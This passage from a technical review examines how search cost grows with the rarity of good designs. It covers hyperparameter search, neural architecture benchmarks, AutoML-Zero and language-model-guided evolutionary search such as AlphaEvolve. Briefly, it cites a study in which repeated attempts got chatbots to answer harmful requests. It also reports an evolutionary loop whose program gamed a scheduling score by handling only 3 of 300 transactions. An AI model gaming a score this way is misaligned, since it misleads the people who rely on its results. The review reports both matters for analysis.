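As the estimates by Lourie and colleagues suggested, good settings are often less rare than the number of hyperparameters implies. Suppose there are seven hyperparameters and a quarter of each one's range is good. The probability that a random configuration is good is (1/4)⁷, or one in 16,384, if all seven matter, but one in 16 if only two do.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that tuning a small neural network is more like the second case. They drew 256 random configurations for each of eight image-classification tasks and fitted a Gaussian process to the scores to estimate how sensitive they were to each hyperparameter. In the trials that varied seven hyperparameters, only one to four mattered much on any one task. The learning rate mattered on every task, but the other important hyperparameters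 varied. For example, the number of hidden units was important for telling tall rectangles from wide ones, while a penalty on large weights was important for recognizing rotated digits.

This explains why random search did so well against grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of each hyperparameter, so if only one hyperparameter matters, six of the trials repeat values already tested. Nine random trials test nine different values of it. In Bergstra and Bengio's experiments, 8 random trials did at least as well as grids that averaged 100 trials. Two random trials were often enough to do reasonably well on tasks with one or two important hyperparameters, while tasks with three or four consistently needed at least eight.

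Adding any number of hyperparameters that make no difference leaves the hit rate unchanged, but adding options that can do harm lowers it. When Bergstra and Bengio also let the search choose how to preprocess the images, it needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, though, it found better models than it had in the smaller space.

Bergstra and Bengio use the term "low effective dimensionality" for the pattern in which only a few hyperparameters matter much. This pattern supports the claim that good settings can be found in few trials, but it is weaker support for guided search in particular, because it also reduces 1/p, the expected number of trials, for random search. A guided method can gain more by learning during the search which hyperparameters matter and concentrating on those. But it has to learn this again for each task, and if a handful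 of random trials is enough anyway, guidance can save only a few.

### Where the argument fails

The advantage of guided search depends on similar designs having similar scores, partial progress raising the score, and noise being small enough for the searcher to see that progress. How far real design spaces meet these conditions has to be measured, but the 20-bit string example shows what happens when they don't hold.

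The first variation changes the scoring so that the exact target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. This is the needle from the no-free-lunch argument, so guidance doesn't help, and the evolutionary algorithm accepts every change until it hits the target by chance.

A plateau is a milder version of this problem. Suppose the string is divided into blocks and the score rises only when a whole block is correct. Even if the searcher knows where the blocks are and redraws one at a time until it is right, a block of g bits takes about 2ᵍ trials.

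| Bits per block | Number of blocks | Average trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

A few small plateaus add little to the search effort, but a single large one can account for nearly all of it. The search for a new learning rule might hit such a plateau if the rule does nothing useful until several of its parts are in place.

On a deceptive landscape, improvements in score lead away from the target. Suppose the score is the number of wrong bits, except that the exact target scores highest. The evolutionary algorithm will almost certainly end up with every bit wrong, and from there it can improve only by flipping all 20 bits at once, which has a chance of 1/20²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. Hwang and colleagues cite functions on which this algorithm needs on the order of nⁿ trials, although trying every string would take only 2ⁿ. Guided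 search can therefore be far worse than random search. Making every second trial a random draw limits the damage, because it keeps the average number of trials to about twice that of random search.

Hwang and colleagues also describe "long path" problems, in which the score keeps rising along a winding path to the target, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the string's length. Some other failures are due more to the search method than to the problem. On some functions, mutation alone takes exponential time, while an algorithm that also combines parts of two parents takes only polynomial time.

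White and colleagues tested hill climbing in NAS-Bench-201 after replacing the score of each of the 15,625 architectures with a random number, so that neighbours' scores were unrelated. The space then had 616 local optima, and only 0.7% of starting points led to the best architecture. Each climb tested 24 neighbours per round for about 2.6 rounds, so reaching the best architecture would take roughly 8,600 trials. Drawing architectures at random without repeats would take about 7,800, so hill climbing no longer had any advantage.

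With the real scores from single training runs, there were 55 local optima, and 6.7% of starts reached the best architecture. When White and colleagues averaged three runs of each architecture to reduce noise, the number of local optima fell to 21, and 47.4% of starts succeeded. By the same rough calculation, the search takes about 1,800 trials with single runs and 270 with averaged ones. Averaging triples the training needed for each trial, but on these figures it still cuts total training by more than half.

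## The case that capable models change how cost grows

A mutation rule alters a network without information about which changes have worked elsewhere. A language model's training text includes much of the published research on neural networks, so it tends to suggest changes that a researcher might try. People who use language models to propose designs argue that designs a random sampler would very rarely produce can therefore be common among a model's suggestions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, point out that handwritten mutation rules are hard to devise and may miss what matters in a particular field. A model's general knowledge removes the need to list the possible mutations in advance.

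They also argue that a language model can get more information from a failed trial. Evolutionary search uses little from a trial except its score. A language model can also use the error messages, run time and code to propose a repair for the specific fault. If its diagnosis is right, one failure can rule out a family of designs.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, put a language model inside an evolutionary search over computer programs. AlphaEvolve works as follows:

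1. A person supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system draws a parent program from its stored population, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores, adding instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
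4. A language model replies with an edit, which lists the lines to remove from the parent and the lines to put in their place.
5. The system applies the edit and scores the result automatically. Users can put easier tests first, so that weak programs never reach the expensive ones.
6. The new program joins the population with its score, and the cycle starts again.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The model's reply increases the number of residual blocks from three to six and switches to an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's weights) that also discourages large weights. A mutation rule could make these standard improvements only if someone had already included them as options, and even then it would rarely choose both together.

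AlphaEvolve's best-known result for AI training is a faster kernel, a small program that runs on an accelerator chip. The kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of that time before. The work took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind (2025) said it replaced weeks of engineering when it announced the system. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central computation in most language models, by 32%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

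These gains are substantial, but they were reported without hit rates, so they don't show how cost grows with rarity. A comparison of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve is more relevant. FunSearch used millions of model samples and did no better with larger models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, perhaps a thousandfold reduction, and improves with more capable models. But AlphaEvolve also edits whole files instead of one short function, includes more background in its prompts, and works on different problems, so the better model can't explain the whole reduction. Novikov and colleagues tested some of these components separately on the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. With the same compute, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model or when it edited the starting program every time instead of building on earlier results.

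Published successes can also leave out the cost of unsuccessful runs. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, note that FunSearch's reported hit rate was 4 in 140 runs, while the published results for many later systems include only the best run. At FunSearch's rate, each hit costs as much as 35 runs on average.

### A better constant or a lower exponent

Suppose a design proposed by the model meets the capability threshold with probability q, and a randomly drawn design does so with probability p. If q is k times p however rare the designs are, each find takes 1/k as many attempts on average, and only the constant C improves. The exponent falls only if the ratio of q to p increases as designs become rarer.

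Whether a capable model changes how search cost grows depends on what the model knows. Suppose a good design requires getting several independent choices right, each with ten options. The table gives the average number of proposals that a random sampler and three hypothetical models would each need.

| Choices that must be right | Random sampler | Model always right on three choices, guessing the rest | Model right half the time on every choice | Model right one time in 50 on every choice |
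|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1,000 | 64 | 16 billion |
| 9 | 1 billion | 1 million | 512 | 2,000 trillion |

The model that supplies three of the answers reduces the search by a factor of 1,000 in every row, which improves the constant. The model that is right half the time on every choice has an exponent of log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3. Its answers are much less certain, but it helps with each new requirement, so the reduction grows as requirements are added.

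The last column represents the main objection to using language models for this purpose. A language model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, so it tends to propose designs like those people have already published, a bias that a random sampler doesn't have. If the best designs depend on choices that researchers have overlooked or dismissed, a model may propose them less often than chance would, and its exponent can exceed 1, as it does in this example, where it is 1.7.

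But a new design usually contains many familiar parts. With eight familiar choices and one unfamiliar one, the model would need 2⁸ × 50 = 12,800 proposals, while the random sampler would need a billion. The model would lose its advantage only if at least five of the nine choices were unfamiliar. The objection is therefore strong for designs that depart from the literature in most respects, but weak for those that add one new idea to a known design.

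Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, met a related problem when they asked models to construct a set of whole numbers with many more distinct differences than sums. The starting program looked only at numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and may include numbers in the millions. Every method they compared stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The score rose to 99% after they removed the starting program, switched to another model and told it that the known solution was sparse. The bias came at least partly from the starting program and not from the model's training, but it shows how a misleading prior can keep a search away from good solutions.

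Some of the knowledge that people attribute to a model may come from whoever wrote the prompt. In a task about packing circles into a square, Xing and colleagues found that the prompt for one system, ShinkaEvolve, recommended a suitable optimization library by name. Their own search eventually found the library without this hint, so in this case the hint mainly saved time.

### The power law of repeated sampling

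The simplest way to use a language model as a proposer is to give it the same problem many times and keep any attempt that works. If p is the chance that one of the model's attempts solves a given problem, the chance of having no solution after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. This falls exponentially as k grows and is close to e^(−pk) when p is small.

Across many problems it usually falls much more slowly. Suppose the success rates vary from problem to problem, and near zero their density is c·p^(b−1), where b and c are positive constants. A small b means that many problems have tiny success rates. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all of them. When k is large, only problems with small p contribute much, so

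unsolved share ≈ ∫ e^(−pk) · c·p^(b−1) dp

where the integral runs from zero upward. Substituting u = pk takes a factor of k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves one that doesn't depend on k:

unsolved share ≈ c · k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−u) · u^(b−1) du = c · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. If all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally common, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If b is 0.5, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts.

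Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved this result and its converse, under mild conditions. The converse is that if the unsolved share follows a power law, the success rates must have this kind of density near zero. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers repeatedly tried to get chatbots to answer. Each problem's curve was exponential, as expected, while the average usually followed a power law. One chatbot was an exception because attackers succeeded with every request within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no very hard cases to slow the average down.

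The exponent b describes how many problems are very hard for the model, and is different from the cost exponent. On each problem, repeated sampling is still random search over the model's own proposals, with a cost exponent of exactly 1. A b of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that sampling becomes less effective as it goes on, or that a rare solution takes more than 1/p attempts.

Comparing models of different strengths gives better evidence on whether capability changes how cost grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from several families of models. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family had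 curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on a logarithmic axis means that the stronger model needs fewer attempts by the same factor whether the target is 10% of the problems or 80%, so greater capability improves the constant but does not change the exponent.

The result is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the curves match only approximately. The result also compares language models only with each other. A sampler that strings characters together at random almost never produces a working program, and any of these models has an enormous advantage over it that surely grows with the length of the program.

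The saving also shrinks once the compute that larger models use is counted. Brown and colleagues found that, with equal compute, a model with 8 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 70 billion on three of four datasets. On the fourth, competitive programming, the larger model almost always solved more for the same compute. All eight models in another family, Pythia, failed every one of those programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. A larger model may therefore be worth the extra compute mainly where successes are very rare. That would fit a lower exponent, but one dataset is not enough to establish it.

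### Evolution against sampling at equal cost

An evolutionary loop needs longer prompts than repeated sampling because each prompt includes earlier programs. Providers charge for each token, or fragment of text, that a model reads or writes. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of proposals therefore give the loop a larger budget.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) with independent sampling from the same model, GPT-5 mini. They replayed 600 evolutionary runs, 40 per method on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. They also drew 8,000 independent programs per task. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. They compared the best scores at equal token budgets,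 which ranged from 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task.

Evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of those 12 sampling did slightly better. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution "largely vanishes" at equal cost.

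That conclusion is about scores, and a small difference in score can mean a large difference in cost. Oved and colleagues also report how much the last doubling of samples improved sampling's score. Dividing evolution's lead by that improvement, on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough estimate of how many more doublings sampling would need to catch up.

| Task | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples | Further doublings needed at that pace |
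|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 1.37% | 15 to 18 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1% to 4% | 0.00% | No estimate, since sampling had stopped improving |
| Scheduling transactions | 2% to 4% | 0.44% | 5 to 9 |
| Planning data transfers | −1% to 5% | 3.63% | 1 or 2 at most |
| Scheduling requests to language models | About 0% | 0.38% | About 1 at most |

Fifteen doublings is a factor of about 33,000. The estimate is crude, and gains from sampling usually shrink, so the true factor could be larger. By this estimate, the advantage of evolution ranges from almost nothing to several orders of magnitude, depending on the task. The advantage seems unlikely to be an artifact of how cost is counted on the Heilbronn problem, or even on circle packing, where more sampling had stopped helping.

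The experiments by Xing and colleagues allow a more direct estimate of the exponent. They gave open-weight models up to 512 calls and split them in different ways between breadth, N, the number of edits tried in each generation, and depth, T, the number of generations. A single generation of 512 is plain sampling, while 512 generations of one edit is a single line of successive revisions. They fitted the remaining gap to the best published score with a formula equivalent to

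gap = G × T^(−d) × N^(−w) × e^(c · ln T · ln N)

where G, d, w and c are fitted constants. The last factor equals 1 when either T or N is 1. Sampling alone therefore reduces the gap as N^(−w), and revision alone as T^(−d). To reach the same gap, revision needs T = N^(w/d) calls, so the ratio w/d is a cost exponent, with rarity measured among the model's own first proposals.

For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Heilbronn problem, w is 0.168 and d is 0.363, so halving the gap takes 62 times as many independent samples but fewer than 7 times as many successive revisions. The exponent is about 0.46, compared with 0.82 on circle packing. This fits Oved's results, where evolution gained much more on the Heilbronn problem than on circle packing. On a third task, placing 16 points so that the greatest and smallest distances between them are as similar as possible, the exponent is 1.39.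 Revision alone scales worse than sampling there, and a mixture of the two does best. Xing and colleagues warn that their formula summarizes the data and is not a predictive law, so the exact values deserve little weight.

None of this yet shows that greater capability lowers the exponent. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ratio was almost unchanged on circle packing, at 0.84, but fell from 1.39 to 0.70 on the task with 16 points. When Xing and colleagues counted computation instead of calls, most of the larger models' lead disappeared. Search does seem to require a minimum level of capability, though. Llama-3.1-8B, a somewhat older model, produced no valid answer to the Heilbronn problem in 512 calls with OpenEvolve, and a search can't improve on earlier results if it has none. Capability may matter most by making revision work on problems where it would otherwise fail.

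Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a much smaller budget of 600,000 tokens per problem. The 40 problems came from past programming contests for the best approximate solution. Plain sampling scored 1,426 points on average, and their version of ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402. A simpler refinement method scored 1,560. It wrote a program from the problem statement, revised it up to five times using test results, then started again. Within the budget, sampling tested about 96 programs per problem, refinement 54, and ShinkaEvolve only 27, because its prompts included programs from a growing archive. OpenEvolve, which also keeps an archive, scored about 200 points below refinement in a separate batch.

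These results support Oved's finding that archive-based evolution can be a poor use of tokens, but they don't support a return to plain sampling. However, when Xu and colleagues tested FlashEvolve, their own refinement method, on a second benchmark and on ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, its leads over sampling were too small to distinguish from chance. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the methods they compared scored within 42 points of each other.

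Beck and colleagues got a similar result with hill climbing, using a model to make the edits and keeping no archive. Hill climbing beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing and a number theory problem, but made no difference on the task with the misleading starting program. Adding archives or other ways to increase diversity didn't help. The two methods were matched on the number of model replies, not tokens, but both put one program in each prompt, so their token use probably differs less than in Oved's comparison.

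The evidence is mixed on whether a search should build on its best program so far. Beck and colleagues got their gains by doing so, but Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit from starting each round of revisions from the best program instead of the problem statement. Budget may explain part of the difference. ShinkaEvolve was still improving when Xu and colleagues doubled its budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used budgets about 50 to 80 times larger than Xu's and found that even the ranking of evolutionary methods depends on budget. On the data-transfer task, EvoX was the worst of three methods with a single run and the best with forty.

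The results also conflict on how much the task determines the outcome. When Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again gained a lot on the Heilbronn problem and little on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution's lead on the data-transfer task rose from almost nothing to between 53% and 59%. The value of a loop therefore depends on the combination of model and task.

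Evidence that models learn why a design failed is mixed. Xu and colleagues removed error messages and detailed results from the feedback, leaving only the total score and the number of test cases with a valid answer. The refinement method then fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next revision, down from 52%. The model was clearly using the extra information, but final scores fell by too little to rule out chance. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from showing the model the output of its previous program.

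A loop can also produce programs that score well without doing the task. In the transaction-scheduling task, one program scored five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues checked for this, AdaEvolve's lead fell from 406% to 2%. A search for rare high scores is especially likely to find such programs, so the cost per genuine find has to include the cost of checking.

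Token budgets matter less when each trial involves training a network. In Beck's experiments, generating programs took longer than testing them, but training a candidate design can take hours and cost far more than generating it. Comparing methods at equal numbers of proposals is then fairer, and it slightly favours evolution. On the Heilbronn problem, evolution's lead with equal proposals was 31% to 33%.

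## Measured cost in design spaces with known rarity

Measuring a cost exponent requires knowing how rare the designs are. Researchers know this for a few small design spaces in which they trained every design, and for some spaces in which each trial takes so little compute that they could draw random designs until a few succeeded.

### Every image classifier in NAS-Bench-101

To build NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues trained every network three times at each training length, which took more than 100 years of processing time on Google's TPU chips. Anyone can now simulate a search without training anything, by looking up each network's score and adding up the recorded training times.

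Ying and colleagues ran seven search methods 500 times each. Each run could use up to 10 million seconds of recorded training time, enough to train about 5,000 networks in full. The best three methods were an evolutionary method that removes the oldest member of its population and two forms of Bayesian optimization, SMAC and BOHB. All three began to outperform random search after about 25 networks, matched random search's final result about five times faster, and kept improving after that. TPE, another Bayesian method, did no better than random search, so a space can have structure that some guided methods fail to use.

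These results allow a rough estimate of the exponent. The best of 5,000 random draws is typically about a one-in-5,000 design, and evolution matched it after about 1,000 trials. At one in 25, the two methods were level. Designs therefore became 200 times rarer while evolution's trials increased 40-fold, which gives

a ≈ log 40 / log 200 ≈ 0.7

This is only an estimate from two points on averaged curves. Part of the widening lead is a start-up effect, since evolution begins with random networks and can't get ahead until it has results to build on. In a longer comparison, the lead might have stopped growing at five or ten times.

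There was also little accuracy to gain from a better search method, since 2,000 random trials already come within about half a point of the best. A fivefold reduction in compute is useful, but stopping random search early would lose little accuracy.

Ying and colleagues trained all the networks with the same settings, which they chose for their average performance on 50 random networks. A design that needs unusual settings could therefore look worse than it is. To check this, they used data from Klein and Hutter, who had varied both architecture and training settings. The ranking of architectures under shared settings correlated at 0.92 with their ranking when each had its own best settings, and the two rankings agreed most closely near the top. The rare designs therefore probably don't stand out only because of the shared settings, at least for networks of this kind.

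### Being close to a good design

In NAS-Bench-101, 35.4% of designs lie within six edits of a top design. However, making up to six edits to one design's encoding can produce about 800,000 different encodings, many of them invalid. This closeness is therefore limited evidence for local search, since it saves little work unless the scores indicate which edits lead toward a top design.

The figure is also lower than chance would produce. If the 11,570 encodings of the top twelve networks were scattered at random among the 510 million, an average point would have about 18 of them within six edits, and almost every point would have at least one. The top designs must therefore be bunched together, which helps a search that starts nearby but leaves most starting points farther from any top design.

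The scores themselves are better evidence. Ying and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise as networks get closer to the best one, starting about six edits away. The rise is uneven, though. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) counted 5,908 local optima among about 359,000 configurations in this benchmark, or one in 61, and described the landscape as "far from unimodal".

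Local optima this common could explain why Den Ottelander and colleagues found almost no difference between random search and more sophisticated methods on NAS-Bench-101. White and colleagues got a result more favourable to guided search on the same benchmark. They gave each method 300 evaluations and repeated the comparison 200 times. Hill climbing beat random search, evolution and Bayesian optimization when each score was an average of three training runs, and did about as well as Bayesian optimization when each score came from one run. Unlike White's team, Den Ottelander's team rewarded small networks as well as accurate ones. They also point out that the benchmark includes invalid designs, and that how a method handles these can substantially change its search. Guided search therefore has a modest advantage on this benchmark, which depends on the experimental setup.

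### Hill climbing with and without structure

The hill-climbing experiment that White and colleagues ran on NAS-Bench-201, with one climb from each of the 15,625 designs, allows a more direct count. Each round tests 24 neighbours, so

trials per success ≈ 24 × rounds per climb / share of starts that succeed

The results depend heavily on the kind of score.

| Score of each design | Local optima | Rounds per climb | Starts that reach the best design | Trials per success | Training runs per success |
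|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 5.36 | 47.4% | 270 | 810 |
| Single run | 55 | 4.97 | 6.71% | 1,780 | 1,780 |
| Random number | 616 | 2.56 | 0.717% | 8,600 | Not applicable |

Random search without repeats needs about 7,800 trials, 4 to 29 times as many as hill climbing on real scores, if an averaged score counts as one trial.

The trial counts are approximate because successive neighbourhoods overlap. After a climb changes one connection, the previous design and the other three options for that connection have already been tested, so at most 20 of the 24 neighbours are new. Counting each design once per climb reduces the three figures to about 240, 1,560 and 7,800.

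Random scores remove the advantage because the neighbours of a good design are then no better than other designs. A climb still improves at first, since the best of 24 random scores usually beats the current one, but these improvements don't bring it closer to the best design. It also gets stuck quickly. With random scores, a design has a 1/25 chance of beating all 24 neighbours, so the space should have about 625 local optima, close to the 616 that White and colleagues counted.

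Even the 0.717% success rate seems to have been lucky. It corresponds to 112 successful starts, while the formula that White and colleagues derived for random scores gives an average of about 53, or 0.34%. At that rate, hill climbing needs roughly 16,500 trials per success, close to the 15,625 for random search with repeats. Random search with repeats is the fairer comparison because a new climb can also retest designs from earlier climbs.

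### What noise costs

The first two rows of the table describe the same designs, so the difference between them comes from noise. One lucky run can make an ordinary design look like a local optimum, which stops the climb. Noise can also hide the neighbour that leads toward the best design. Using single runs barely changes the length of a climb but makes success seven times less likely.

White and colleagues recommend reducing noise in training where possible. Their comparisons allow searches the same number of evaluations with averaged scores as with single ones, so the averaged searches would take three times as much training in practice. Averaging still does better in the table's last column, which counts every run. Repeating only the runs with close scores would probably take even less training.

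White and colleagues found an exception on a version of NAS-Bench-201 that uses small images from the ImageNet collection, where every method did worse with averaged scores. They attribute this to the very high noise in that dataset, but it isn't obvious why more noise at the start should make averaging harmful.

Noise becomes more expensive as a search approaches the best designs, because the differences there are smaller. Suppose that repeated runs of one design have a standard deviation of σ, and that two designs differ by d on average. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each design needs about

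n = 8 × (σ/d)²

runs. Designs that differ by as much as the noise need 8 runs each, and designs that differ by a quarter as much need 128. In a space with two effective hyperparameters, by the formula of Lourie and colleagues, the remaining gap to the best design shrinks in proportion to the hit rate. Once that gap is smaller than the noise, a design that is half as common takes twice as many random trials to find and four times as many runs to recognize. Only the finalists need all those runs, but a guided search that reaches rare designs cheaply may still spend most of its compute telling them apart.

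### Whole learning programs in AutoML-Zero

The tabular benchmarks cover designs no rarer than one in a few hundred thousand. In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues measured evolution's advantage for designs as rare as one in 10¹². Each candidate was a program with three parts that set up its variables, made predictions, and learned from examples.

The rarity measurements used simple regression tasks, where a program has to learn how a label depends on eight input numbers. In the linear task, the label is a weighted sum of the inputs. The affine task adds a constant to that sum. The search had to find either a whole program or only the part that learns. A program was acceptable if it had a lower error than a hand-written reference program.

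Real and colleagues first ran long random searches to measure the fraction of programs that were acceptable. They then ran many short evolutionary searches with the same total number of evaluations and compared the success rates. The last column below is the random figure divided by evolution's advantage.

| Task | Random programs per acceptable one | Evolution's advantage | Programs evolution tested per acceptable one |
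|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learning part only | 10⁶ | 2.9 times | 340,000 |
| Linear, whole program | 10⁷ | 5.6 times | 1.8 million |
| Affine, learning part only | 10⁹ | 150 times | 6.7 million |
| Affine, whole program | 10¹² | 23,000 times | 43 million |

The measured advantage in the last row is more than a thousand times larger than either a better constant alone or an exponent of about 0.9 would predict. Either would fit the second row, but they predict advantages of only 5 and 16 times, respectively, in the last.

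Adding the constant to the task made acceptable learning procedures 1,000 times rarer, but evolution had to test only 19 times as many candidates to find one. When the search covered whole programs, success became 100,000 times rarer and evolution had to test 24 times as many. The number of candidates tested therefore grew as rarity raised to a power of about 0.43 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. In their larger experiments, Real and colleagues tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. At that speed, finding one acceptable program for the hardest task would take 3 to 16 core-years with random search and one to six core-hours with evolution.

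Evolution does well here because partly correct programs can score better than useless ones. In a longer experiment on image data, the first successful programs made predictions with fixed weights. Later ones learned the weights with a flawed version of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. Their descendants fixed the flaw, then improved the learning rate and added nonlinear operations.

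Each short evolutionary search tested 10,000 programs on the first three tasks and 100,000 on the last, so only about one search in 35 succeeded on the easiest task and one in 430 on the hardest. Restarting hundreds of times kept the average number of programs tested per success low, and a single long search might have done worse.

Real and colleagues counted at most one success per evolutionary search to avoid counting copies of the same program, which slightly understates evolution's success rate. But they also chose the length of the searches to suit each task, and their figures leave out the compute used to find a good length, which favors evolution.

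### What the figures imply for the exponent

Fitting the formula for trials per hit to all four AutoML-Zero tasks gives

trials per hit ≈ 6,000 × (1/p)^0.33

Evolution's exponent is much lower than random search's, but its constant is thousands of times larger. Under this fit, evolution would be more efficient than random search only for programs rarer than about one in 400,000. This threshold extrapolates beyond the measured tasks, but it suggests why a method could look useless when good designs are common and still be far better than random search when they are rare.

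The break-even point must vary between spaces, because evolution was ahead of random search after only about 25 networks in NAS-Bench-101. The exponent also varies, and is about 0.7 in NAS-Bench-101. NAS-Bench-201 has only one level of rarity, which isn't enough to estimate the exponent and the constant separately. If the constant is 1, the exponent is 0.77 with single runs and 0.69 with averaged runs, counting every training run.

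A plausible reason for the difference is that designs are rare for different reasons. An acceptable program in AutoML-Zero is rare because it needs many correct instructions, but a program with only a few of them earns partial credit, as with the 20-bit string, and this helps guide the search. The top image classifiers are rare mainly because the standard is strict. Thousands of networks score almost as well, and the small differences between them offer the search little guidance.

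Real and colleagues changed the rarity by changing the task, so their results don't show whether the low exponent holds when a searcher demands better and better performance on one task. Four points from four different tasks are also too few to show that the exponent stays the same at greater rarity, but they do make an exponent of 1 very hard to defend as a general rule.

### Are the spaces too small or the tasks too easy?

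All of this evidence comes from small networks or simple tasks, so it may not apply to the designs that people most want to find. Ying and colleagues partly tested this concern by repeating a comparison on the 64,500 smallest designs in their benchmark. As in the full space, evolution that removes the oldest member beat evolution that removes the worst, and both beat random search. But the full space is less than seven times larger, so this result does little to predict what happens in a space of 10¹⁸ designs.

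Den Ottelander and colleagues searched two benchmarks of 208,537 networks each and a space of about 104 billion networks, where each trial took 6.5 minutes on average. They concluded from their experiments as a whole that local search substantially outperforms random search and comes close to the best evolutionary methods. However, they could run each method only six times in the large space, and nobody knows that space's best designs or how rare they are.

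Their smaller benchmarks also show that finding all the best networks can take many evaluations. On one of them, the goal was to find every network that no other network beat on both accuracy and efficiency. The strongest evolutionary method came close quickly, but only 21 of its 30 runs had found the complete set after 100,000 evaluations, nearly half the number of networks in the space.

NAS-Bench-301 covers a space of about 10¹⁸ image classifiers. Its scores come from statistical models fitted to a sample of trained networks, because training them all would be impossible. White and colleagues found that hill climbing beat the other methods here too when they kept noise to a minimum, and that search became less effective as they added noise. This is some evidence that very large spaces have useful structure. But a fitted model tends to smooth over irregularities missing from its data, so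 the real space may be harder to climb. The best design is also unknown, so we can't calculate an exponent from this experiment.

The tasks in AutoML-Zero are also easy in that people already knew how to solve them. Real and colleagues used this knowledge to simplify the search, allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the program's length to match. Without these restrictions, random search would have found no solutions to count. The measured hit rates therefore describe spaces that people had already narrowed to fit a known solution.

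When Real and colleagues moved to nonlinear tasks, random search found no solutions. Evolution found a two-layer neural network and the standard procedure for training it, although they again allowed only the required operations. This suggests that evolution's advantage keeps growing on harder tasks, but the rate of growth can't be calculated because random search had no successes to count.

Real and colleagues then removed most of the restrictions and evolved programs that learned to distinguish pairs of image categories. Each experiment used 10,000 processor cores, usually for five days, or about 137 core-years. The evolved program beat a conventional two-layer network in 13 of 20 experiments, so each success took about 210 core-years. The best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the conventional network. Evolution made possible a search that random sampling could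 never have completed, but it still took a lot of computing, and most of what it found was already known. Real and colleagues described the work as preliminary and said it had not yet produced a fundamentally new algorithm.

Exponents for harder problems are difficult to measure because estimating a hit rate p by random sampling takes at least 1/p trials, and several times that for a reliable figure. AutoML-Zero could measure a hit rate of one in 10¹² because each trial took a fraction of a millisecond. If each trial took an hour, the same measurement would be impossible. The staged sampling that Zuev describes could estimate much lower hit rates, but it works well only if small changes to good designs produce better ones, which is itself in dispute.

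### Measurements on language models

Recent work on language models provides hit rates but little evidence about exponents. Lourie and colleagues (2026) used random search throughout. For their 134-million-parameter model, 28% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. A guided search has almost no room to improve on random search there, since it may use four trials just getting started.

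A stricter standard wouldn't necessarily make good settings very rare. Lourie and colleagues found that the effective number of hyperparameters falls to one in their larger models. With one effective hyperparameter, a standard 100 times stricter makes good settings only ten times rarer, if their formula holds all the way to the optimum. For the same model, about 36 random trials would get within 0.001 bits of the best loss, if noise didn't hide differences that small. Smaller models have more effective hyperparameters, so their good settings become rare faster as the standard rises.

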